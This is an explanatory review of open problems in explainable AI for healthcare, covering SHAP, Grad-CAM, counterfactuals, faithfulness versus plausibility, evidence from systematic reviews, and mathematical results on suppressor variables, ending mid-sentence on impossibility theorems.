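# Open problems in explainable AI for healthcare

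## What it means to explain a medical AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output. In healthcare, the output may be a diagnosis, a marked region on a scan, a suggested treatment or an estimate of risk. Explanations are in demand because developers now train programs on thousands of patient records to turn measurements into predictions, and the resulting function often has too many parts for anyone to follow. Researchers call such a model a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models whose workings a company keeps secret.

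*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* presents a case from past records in which a model estimated an intensive care patient's risk of dying in hospital at 0.84. The patient had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, was 4.1 millimoles per litre. The patient also had a high score on a quick bedside check for sepsis and a very high ratio of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to the blood protein albumin. An explanation program assigned 0.31 of the risk score to that ratio.

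Whether the 0.31 explains anything depends on who is asking. The doctor has a few minutes and wants to know whether to believe the alert and whether it points to something treatable. The patient, or more likely the family, wants to know what the number means for the care they will get and whether they can dispute a decision based on it. A developer wants the full list of inputs the model uses, to find faults and drop the useless ones. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race shifts the score without good reason, which no single patient's breakdown can show. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) set out similar questions for physicians, developers and regulators, and conclude that no single explanation can answer them all.

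Each of these questions is an information need, something a particular user wants to know. A user's job title is only a rough guide to their needs. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts users by their knowledge and goals. Developers know the technology but little medicine, doctors know medicine but little about the technology, auditors know some of both, and patients usually know little of either. But the same paper notes that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may differ a good deal in how much time they have and how far they trust automation. One physician can also have several needs. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) lists questions such as why the algorithm did what it did, whether to trust the result, and how to correct an error.

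This variety makes the word "explanation" hard to define. In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) asked 39 clinicians, developers and theorists to rate definitions in a Delphi study, which surveys experts in rounds to look for agreement. In the first round, many participants struggled to rate the definitions because the answer depended so much on who needed the explanation and why. The second round produced a definition broad enough to cover nearly everything discussed below: an explanation is a tool that gives a user insight into how a model works, what it is for, and why it produced a particular output.

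### The main kinds of explanation

The most direct way to explain a medical AI system is to build an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a doctor to read, such as a small decision tree or a short scoring rule. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents a scorecard for death in hospital that uses 15 variables, most of them the highest or lowest reading from the first 24 hours in intensive care. An age over 80 adds 13 points, mechanical ventilation 9 and metastatic cancer 10. A total of 50 points corresponds to a risk of 12.7%, and 67 points to 50%. The doctor can see where every point came from and spot a mistyped value without a second program to explain the model.

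A readable model can be about as accurate as a more complex one, though people often assume otherwise. Zhu and colleagues tested their scorecards on records from other hospitals, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 15-variable scorecard reached 0.859. Two established scores, SAPS II, which uses 17 variables, and APACHE IVa, which uses 142, reached 0.844 and 0.873. In a separate comparison, random forests (large collections of decision trees) scored highest among the black-box models. They had about a million parameters, while the scorecards had at most 82, and Zhu and colleagues judge the performance comparable.

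Rudin, who co-authored the scorecard, concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever the data come as a table of meaningful variables, because complex models seldom perform much better on such data. The case is strong for risk scores and weaker for images, where Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define. Calling a model interpretable also does not guarantee that it is easy to understand. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2021), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, observe that a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. And a reader who sees that a variable earns points still does not know why it earns them, a difficulty that the mathematics of attribution makes precise.

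Most of the other kinds are post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for models that weren't designed to be readable. The most common is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its importance to the output. A global attribution has one number per input for the whole model, while a local attribution has a separate set for each patient. A doctor deciding about one patient learns little from a global attribution showing that age matters across the cohort. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of sepsis models and found that 64 reported an explanation method, most often SHAP, but usually as a global ranking.

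SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the share of input *i* as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

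where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*. The bracket is the change that *i* makes when it joins the group. The fraction in front is a weight: imagine the inputs arriving one at a time in every possible order, and it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The whole formula is therefore the average change that *i* makes, taken over all orders.

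For example, suppose a toy model gives a risk of 0.1 to a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 0.3 with high lactate only, 0.2 with low blood pressure only, and 0.6 with both. For a patient with both, the two findings can be added in either order, and each order has weight one half.

| Order of arrival | Added by high lactate | Added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
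| Blood pressure first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Lactate receives 0.3 and blood pressure 0.2, which together account for the rise from 0.1 to 0.6. On its own, lactate would add only 0.2 and blood pressure only 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the two findings occur together, and the rule splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only the two final numbers cannot tell that this happened, or predict what the model would do if one finding went away. If lactate returned to normal, the toy model's output would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, a drop of 0.4 rather than the 0.3 attributed to lactate.

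The shares also depend on the starting point. Shapley attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a chosen reference output, typically the model's average (*The Explanation Game*, 2019). The toy example started from a patient with neither finding. If it had started from an average risk of 0.25, the shares would have had to sum to 0.35, even though the patient and the model were unchanged.

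A real model adds two practical difficulties. First, most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to simulate its absence, commonly by averaging the output over other patients' values for that input. This treats the inputs as independent, but lactate and blood pressure, for example, are related. Second, the number of groups doubles with each new input, reaching 32,768 with 15 inputs, so for most models SHAP has to estimate the average from a sample of groups. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. These are sensible rules for dividing up a prediction, but none of them concerns what a clinician wanted to know.

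A heatmap is feature attribution drawn over an image, with warm colours where the pixels counted most. A common way to make one for a chest X-ray is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for networks that process an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a small grid that records where in the image its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score for, say, pneumonia would respond to a change in it, adds the weighted grids together and discards negative values. The result is a coarse grid that looks smooth only because it is stretched to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so one cell would span 2.5 centimetres on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide.

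On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "cat" covers only the cat, so the method can tell classes apart. Rudin objects that location is still only part of an explanation. Rudin shows attention maps, a related kind of heatmap, for a photograph of a dog, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the left lung learns which area the network relied on, but not how the network used it.

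Counterfactual explanations state what would have to change in the input for the output to change. For the toy patient, one counterfactual is that the risk would be 0.2 if lactate were normal. Markus and colleagues cite a published diabetes example, which tells a person that their risk score would be 0.51 if their two-hour insulin level were 154.3. They consider this form easy for clinicians and patients to discuss, since doctors already talk in thresholds. The danger is that people may read a counterfactual as medical advice. Haufe and colleagues stress that it describes a change in the model's output, and that the patient's condition may not change at all. If a disease causes a symptom and the model uses that symptom, suppressing the symptom lowers the predicted risk but does not treat the disease.

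Doctors also reason from earlier patients, and some systems explain a prediction by retrieving similar cases. Combi and colleagues describe one for breast cancer in which a black-box model predicts whether the tumour will return and a second component finds comparable past patients. In a questionnaire, 32 oncologists assessed the system favourably. Their answers are evidence about whether doctors find it useful, but they cannot show that the retrieved patients had anything to do with the prediction, because one program made the prediction and another chose the cases. Only models that themselves predict from the most similar patients on record, as in the nearest-neighbour method, avoid this problem. Markus and colleagues looked for ways to measure the quality of example-based explanations and found none.

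The newest kind of explanation is a written reason from a language model, which can take two easily confused forms. In the first, a separate model computes the risk, SHAP computes each input's share of it, and the language model only turns the numbers into prose. *From Explainability to Action* (2025), a proposal for mental health screening, recommends a one-paragraph summary of this kind for clinicians short of time, with plainer and more empathetic language for patients and audit trails for administrators. In the second, the language model produces both the diagnosis and the reasons for it, so there are no underlying shares to check the prose against. Dhar and colleagues warn that written explanations in general are prone to invention and selective emphasis, and that a well-told account can make readers wrongly believe they have understood.

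### Faithfulness and plausibility

A written reason can be persuasive and wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. For the sepsis patient, an explanation based on high lactate would seem plausible to any intensive-care doctor, but it would be unfaithful if the model had relied on something else, such as which ward ordered the blood test.

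A reader cannot tell by inspecting an explanation whether it is faithful to the model or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its faithfulness would not need the explanation. When researchers ask people to rate an explanation, those people are judging its plausibility.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had done. Such a system would help a doctor who only wants to know when to ignore an alert, but it would mislead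 a developer looking for a fault in the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful when the decision is serious, because they give users confidence in an untrue account. Language models may be especially prone to producing such explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback, which steers a model by people's preferences among its answers, could work against faithfulness, and notes that most evaluations of models' stated reasons test plausibility. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, however, that research on hallucination, where models invent content, often uses "faithful" to mean that text sticks to the user's input. A summary of a patient's record can be faithful in that sense and still misrepresent how the model reached its diagnosis.

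Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, and Rudin notes that if it matched the model completely, it could replace the model. She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. For example, a model that predicts reoffending might use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a simpler model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and anyone who took it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model used race directly.

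Measuring how faithful an explanation is to the model is also difficult. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that different tests rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary from one model or task to another, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

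Predictions are much easier to check than explanations. The hospital will learn whether the patient with a risk of 0.84 survives. One outcome proves little, but if the scores are accurate, about 84 of every hundred patients with that score should die, and anyone with the records can count the deaths. Zhu and colleagues did this kind of check on their main database, dividing the number of actual deaths by the number each score had predicted. The ratio for their 15-variable card was 0.996, almost exactly right. For SAPS II it was 0.485, so that score had predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. A diagnosis can often be checked in a similar way, with a biopsy or a later scan.

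No later event shows whether an explanation was correct. The patient's survival or death does not reveal whether the protein ratio's share of the score was 0.31 or half that. Explanations lack a reference answer, also called ground truth, which is an independent standard for the correct explanation, as distinct from the correct diagnosis. Markus and colleagues attribute this lack to ignorance of the model's inner workings. Large networks do have that problem, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the lack remains even when the workings are fully known. The toy model consists of four known numbers, yet the importance of lactate in it has three correct values, each for a different question: 0.2 if one adds lactate to a patient with no findings, 0.4 if one removes it from a patient with both findings, and 0.3 by Shapley's rule.

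Expert opinion is a poor substitute for the missing standard. Haufe and colleagues note that a specialist may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that medicine does not yet know, or accept an incorrect one because it agrees with established medical knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing artificial data in which they decide beforehand which inputs carry information, but these data do not come from real patients.

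### The main gaps and a proposed remedy

This research has four recurring gaps. First, there is usually no reference answer for what a correct explanation is, so developers can support a claim that a method works with little more than indirect tests and examples that look right. Second, clinical tasks and users differ so widely that success with one, such as a heatmap for radiologists, is little evidence of success with another, such as a risk score for nurses or a letter to a patient. Third, few studies test whether explanations improve what people do. Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, only three included any prospective evaluation, and few connected the explanation to a treatment decision or to clinicians' behavior. Fourth, there are no agreed standards for choosing or judging a method, since Haufe and colleagues consider the existing guidelines, including one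 from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, still too abstract to settle a particular case.

Much of the field has worked method-first, starting with an explanation algorithm and then looking for uses for it. In 2021, Korica, El Gayar and Pang proposed a problem-first approach for healthcare, which starts with a defined clinical problem and what a particular user needs to know, and only then chooses or designs the explanation. Haufe and colleagues argue for this approach more formally.

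## What literature reviews count and what they find missing

Most evidence on how common these gaps are comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search databases with fixed terms, keep the papers that meet stated rules, and tabulate what each paper reports. The results depend on those rules, and most reviews of explainable AI in healthcare include only papers that contain an explanation, so they cannot show how many medical AI studies lack one.

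*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers 213 studies from January 2018 to March 2026, whether or not they explained their models. Forty (18.8%) used an explanation method, 130 stated that they had none, and 43 did not mention it. The review lists Grad-CAM first among the common methods, before SHAP and LIME. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. But the review lists only 15 of the 40 studies individually. Three of those used Grad-CAM, four used SHAP, and the other eight are marked only "yes", with no method named.

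A missing explanation is not always a fault, because some outputs can be checked without one. A surgeon, for example, can compare a model's outline of a tumour directly with the scan. Explanations were rarer in studies of this task. Of the 61 studies that scored the overlap between the model's outline and a reference outline, 6 used an explanation, compared with 34 of the other 152. Explanations were far more common in the sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, where the model outputs only a number. This may be because doctors need an explanation more when they cannot check the output directly, or because SHAP is easy to run on a table of laboratory results.

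Hospitals also use AI to forecast demand for beds, schedule surgery and plan staffing, but few studies of explainable AI examine these uses. *Beyond the black box in healthcare operations* (Brobbey, Bhosale and Ackom, 2026) covers 187 studies from January 2015 to April 2026, of which nine (4.8%) were on operations and 74 on diagnostic imaging. Three of the nine partly adapted the explanation to the recipient's role, and two described a pilot or a working system.

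Brobbey and colleagues searched only for papers that use a term such as "explainable AI", so the 4.8% is the share of explanation research that deals with operations. It does not measure how many operational systems come with explanations. Their PubMed search returned 135 records with those terms and 5,913 without them. They did not screen the extra records, which could easily include a bed-management study that justifies its forecasts without using those terms.

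### Whether anyone checks the explanations

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (Salih, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies that applied an explanation method to Stage B, the early form of heart failure in which the heart is abnormal but the patient has no symptoms. The studies were found in a search on 27 March 2026. Ten did not evaluate their explanations, seven only compared them with published medical findings, and three used what Salih and colleagues class as quantitative tests.

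Comparing an explanation with the literature tests only its plausibility, and weakly, since an author can often find some paper that links a highly ranked input to the disease. Of the three teams that ran quantitative tests, only one tested faithfulness, by masking the highlighted regions and measuring whether the prediction changed. Another checked whether its heatmaps fell on the heart, and the third checked whether its score for changes in the heart behaved as physiology would predict.

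Research on diagnosis from the voice has a similar record of checking explanations. Of the 30 studies reviewed in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, 12 presented explanations without checking them and 10 relied on comparing them with earlier literature. Six tested their explanations on external data, and one compared them with labels from annotators who were not clinicians.

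*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) sorts 36 studies from 2020 to October 2025 by clinical use: 10 in imaging, 16 in diagnosis and 10 in rehabilitation. Five mentioned evaluating the explanations or getting feedback from clinicians, but none did either formally. The sample is limited because the reviewers looked at only the first 20 Google Scholar results for each query and could not obtain 31 of the 115 papers they wanted to read. It still includes good examples of method-first work, such as teams applying SHAP to models that were already readable. One was a prostate cancer model built on logistic regression, whose coefficients directly show how much each input counts.

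*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable figure. Of the 371 studies it covered from 2017 to December 2024, 193 (52%) had validated their explanations in some form. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative metrics. By contrast, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites an earlier review of 69 cancer studies by Mohamed and colleagues, in which 87% of the studies lacked a rigorous assessment of their explanations and 83% excluded clinicians.

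These two results are compatible because "validated in some form" is a much weaker standard than "rigorous". Fotopoulos and colleagues also excluded papers that mentioned explainability without methodological detail, and those papers are probably the least likely to include any validation.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) included 61 studies from searches in April and May 2026. Twenty-seven offered only a qualitative reading of their explanations, 12 used expert review, and six measured whether the explanation fell on the right part of the image. In dentistry too, the share of studies reported as evaluating their explanations would be high if a qualitative reading counted as evaluation, but very low if only a test of faithfulness did.

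### Who takes part in the checking

Across all fields, few papers on explainable AI report testing with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers by keyword. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people were involved in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study.

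That percentage is probably too low. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in healthcare alone in a May 2024 search. Healthcare is unlikely to account for nearly two-thirds of all such studies, because 967 of the 1,346 papers that reached the review's full-text screening were about other fields. Suh and colleagues may have missed papers that tested people but described the test in unexpected words.

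All 82 studies involved users, because this was required for inclusion. The papers that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded are more informative about ordinary practice. Their search terms specified user studies, yet 84 of the 274 papers they found on healthcare applications had none. Another 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested people without relevant knowledge, such as non-medical participants judging breast cancer predictions.

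When researchers recruit users, they mostly recruit doctors. In 75 of the 82 studies, the participants had medical training (including students), and only three studies examined how people with a health condition dealt with explanations. The groups were also small. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, enough to detect only large effects.

These studies measured trust far more often than faithfulness. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well users performed the task, and one that measured whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning. This imbalance is partly unavoidable, since users can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, but it means that many of the studies that found trust don't show whether it was deserved.

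Other reviews also found that few studies involved clinicians. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* identifies only one study that evaluated explanations both against neuropathology and with neurologists. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher share, with 44% of its 43 papers from March 2023 to October 2025 proposing human-centred validation. However, the reviewers selected those 43 papers as the most relevant from a pool of 86, and the proposed validation may not have been carried out.

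### Testing on other data

A model that works at one hospital may fail at another with different scanners or patients, so researchers use external validation, testing the model on data from elsewhere. Brak and colleagues found it in 40 of their 213 brain-tumour studies, coincidentally the same number that used an explanation. Most of the externally validated studies trained a model on one public dataset and tested it on another, such as data from successive editions of the same annual competition. Tests on patients from independent hospitals were rare. Salih and colleagues found external validation in 4 of 20 studies, and Aravindkumar and colleagues found it in none of 36.

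Testing a model's predictions elsewhere does not test its explanations. The model could stay accurate at a second hospital while relying on different inputs, which would mislead a doctor who had learned what to expect from its explanations at the first. Of the four heart studies with external data, one checked for this and reported similar SHAP patterns in both groups of patients.

### Whether anything has changed since 2022

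Reviewers were already making the same complaints in 2022. Zhang, Weng and Lund (2022), in *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Surgery*, examined 27 papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that three (11.1%) had evaluated their explanations. They also criticized small datasets, the lack of an agreed evaluation method, and systems designed without medical experts. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, reviewed 68 articles from 2012 to 2021 and concluded that current techniques barely considered end users.

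It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the shares have improved. Medical experts had assessed the system in all three papers that Zhang and colleagues credited with an evaluation. The nearest recent equivalents are 28% in cancer imaging, 20% in dental imaging and zero in early heart failure. Even if the 27 older papers had been a random sample, the true share at the time could have been anywhere from about 4% to 28%, so the recent results are compatible with improvement, decline or no change.

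LIME was the most common method in the 2022 survey, with 7 of 27 papers, but SHAP was the most common in the 2026 review by clinical use, with 21 of 36. The literature has also grown quickly. Brak and colleagues found one eligible brain-tumour study from 2018 and 82 from 2025. With growth this fast, the number of unchecked explanations can rise even if the share that are checked also rises.

### Which gaps recur

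The table gives the main counts. "All" means the reviewers included only studies with that feature, and a dash means there is no comparable count.

| Review | Studies | Period covered | Used any explanation | Evaluated its quality | Involved clinicians | Tested on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brak and colleagues, brain tumours | 213 | Jan 2018 – Mar 2026 | 40 (18.8%) | – | – | 40 (18.8%) |
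| Aravindkumar and colleagues, by clinical use | 36 | 2020 – Oct 2025 | All | 5 mention some evaluation or feedback; none formal | None formally | 0 |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, user studies | 82 | To May 2024 | All | All, with users | 75 (91%), including students | – |
| Salih and colleagues, early heart failure | 20 | To Mar 2026 | All | 10 (50%), of which 7 by literature only | 0 | 4 (20%) |
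| Brobbey and colleagues, operations | 187, of which 9 on operations | Jan 2015 – Apr 2026 | All | – | – | – |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues, cancer imaging | 371 | 2017 – Dec 2024 | All | 193 (52%) | 104 (28%) by experts or users | – |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues, dental imaging | 61 | To May 2026 | All | 27 (44%) by qualitative reading only | 12 (20%) by expert review | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, diagnosis and surgery | 27 | 2019 – 2021 | All | 3 (11%) | The same 3 | – |

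The shortage of outside testing is the best documented gap, because reviewers define it in roughly the same way and none of the three reviews that counted it found it in more than 20% of studies. Every review that looked for weak checking of explanations found it, but the extent depended on what the reviewers accepted as a check. Reviews also commonly report that studies did not involve clinicians, though work on cancer and dental imaging shows that this is far from universal.

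For other gaps, only one review provides a count. Salih and colleagues found no study that compared explanations between the sexes or between ethnic groups, which a regulator would need to check for bias. Brak and colleagues found none that reported how performance changed with added noise, lower resolution or a different scanner. Only Brobbey and colleagues counted work on hospital operations, and only Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues show how rarely researchers ask patients. Aravindkumar and colleagues raise a problem specific to rehabilitation, where an explanation should stay consistent from one session to the next even if the patient is tired or a sensor has shifted. Gaps counted by only one review may be just as common as those counted by several, since most reviewers did not look for them.

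Agreement between reviews is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they draw on overlapping literature. A 2023 paper that applied Grad-CAM to brain-tumour classification on MRI could meet the criteria for the brain-tumour review, the cancer-imaging review and the review by clinical use. Brobbey and colleagues also included earlier reviews as studies. Adding the totals would therefore count some papers several times. Every total also depends on what the papers report. If a team showed its heatmaps to a radiologist but did not report it, a review would count the study as having involved no clinician.

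Reviews of this kind cannot show that filling a gap would help patients. There is at least a direct reason to expect a benefit from outside testing, since the heart models that Salih and colleagues examined generally did no better on new data and sometimes did worse, and a hospital would want to know that before relying on one. The case for checking explanations is less direct because it depends on whether doctors who see a well-tested explanation make better decisions than doctors who see only the prediction, which has to be tested in an experiment.

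## What mathematics shows about feature attribution

Literature reviews can show that few researchers check their explanations, but not whether the unchecked ones are wrong. In special cases, researchers can determine this mathematically. They create artificial patients, choosing which inputs are informative, then derive the best possible model for those patients and calculate each explanation method's output for that model.

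### Inputs that help without predicting

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the main result with a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that would be worrying at 30 may be ordinary at 75. A good model adjusts for this, so including age improves its predictions even though age alone can't predict the disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

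*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with two inputs, which can stand for blood pressure and age. In the simplest version, patients with the disease have a signal of +1 and healthy patients a signal of −1. The blood-pressure reading is this signal plus a disturbance, and the age input is the disturbance alone. Two patients may have the same reading of 0.5, one with the disease and a disturbance of −0.5, the other healthy with a disturbance of 1.5. Blood pressure alone cannot separate them, but subtracting the age input recovers the signal, which is +1 for the patient with the disease and −1 for the healthy one. A model with a weight of 1 on blood pressure and −1 on age is therefore always right.

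In the fuller version, age predicts the disturbance only partly. The noise has a variance of 0.8 in blood pressure and 0.5 in age, and the two are correlated at 0.8. The best linear model has the weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

where *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise (the square roots of the variances). The ratio *cs*₁/*s*₂, here 1.01, is the amount by which the blood-pressure noise rises on average for each unit of age. The factor α only fixes the overall scale. Blood pressure gets a weight of about 0.70 and age a weight of about −0.71.

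The model is right to weight age so heavily, even though age is unrelated to the disease. Subtracting the part of the reading that age predicts cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to about 0.29 and raises the share of correct diagnoses from about 87% to 97%.

A doctor could easily misread these weights. Suppose a healthy older patient has an age of 1.0 and a blood pressure of 0.2, both measured from the average. The above-average blood pressure alone would suggest the disease. The two-input model computes 0.70 × 0.2 − 0.71 × 1.0 = −0.57 and correctly classifies the patient as healthy. SHAP credits 0.14 to blood pressure and −0.71 to age, so age looks like the main evidence against the disease, although age alone is not evidence either way. The evidence is that the patient's blood pressure is low for that age, which neither SHAP value shows.

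Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs does not help, because a suppressor can rank above an informative input. With noise variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, the same formula gives the informative input a weight of 0.44 and the suppressor a weight of 0.90.

The misreading can also suggest bad medical advice. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who ate breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 is therefore typical both of a healthy person who ate 100 units and of a person with diabetes who ate nothing. For the same glucose reading, a model given both glucose and carbohydrate intake should estimate a lower probability of diabetes when the patient ate more, because the food explains more of the reading. High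 carbohydrate intake therefore has a negative Shapley value, and a reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Glucose in this example is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes. This collider bias can reverse the sign of an informative input's attribution. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose risk of type 2 diabetes rose with body mass index (BMI), but the Shapley values for a high BMI were negative because the other inputs were two measures of blood sugar that both BMI and diabetes affect.

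### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the suppressor problem into a formal test. A method has the statistical association property if every input with a non-zero attribution is statistically associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

*e*ⱼ is the attribution given to input *j*, *X*ⱼ is the input, *Y* is the outcome, and the crossed symbol means "is not independent of". With real data, an attribution counts as nonzero only if it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The condition does not require the converse, so a method can overlook informative inputs and still satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues consider the condition necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of attribution.

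Most popular methods fail this test. The table shows the attribution they give to age in the worked example. Where the attribution depends on the patient, the table uses the healthy older patient.

| Method | How it scores an input | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the input | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weight in a linear model fitted around the patient | Proportional to −0.71 |
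| SHAP, treating inputs as independent | Average change when the input joins a group | −0.71 |
| SHAP, allowing for dependence | The same, with missing inputs estimated from known ones | −0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a reference case and the patient | Non-zero |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Output passed back through the network's layers | Non-zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output as the input varies | A line with slope −0.71 |
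| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the input | Positive |
| Counterfactual | Nearest case on the border between the two diagnoses | Age lower by 0.41, blood pressure higher by 0.40 |

Haufe and colleagues' list also includes the deletion tests that researchers use to judge other methods.

Interpretable models have the same problem. The model in the example has only two inputs and two weights, and the misleading number is one of the weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the common view, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion is too strong, because a doctor can still see exactly how a linear model reaches its output. But the doctor can't tell from the weights what each input has to do with the disease. An intensive-care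 scorecard, for example, doesn't show whether an item's points reflect its own link with death or a correction to another item.

According to Haufe and colleagues, generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, can lead people to make the same mistake. If a model has few inputs, there are fewer to investigate, but any of them could be a suppressor.

These proofs show that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail on hospital data. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real datasets but give no count. Wilming and colleagues expect few real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the outcome, and acknowledge that the correct attribution is unclear for a suppressor that is weakly related to the outcome on its own.

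The property can also be too strict. Suppose people develop a disease if and only if they carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Carriers and non-carriers of either variant have the same 50% risk, so neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although the two together determine it completely. A method with the statistical association property must give both variants an attribution of zero. Martin and Haufe accept that measures that assess one input at a time miss such interactions, which are among the patterns researchers hope to discover with AI. A violation of the property is therefore a warning that an attribution may be misleading, but does not prove it.

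### Impossibility theorems

The suppressor examples concern what an attribution implies about the disease. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution at least shows how the model behaves, for example whether a patient's risk score would rise, fall or stay the same if their lactate were slightly higher.

Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often cite these properties as reasons to trust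 them.

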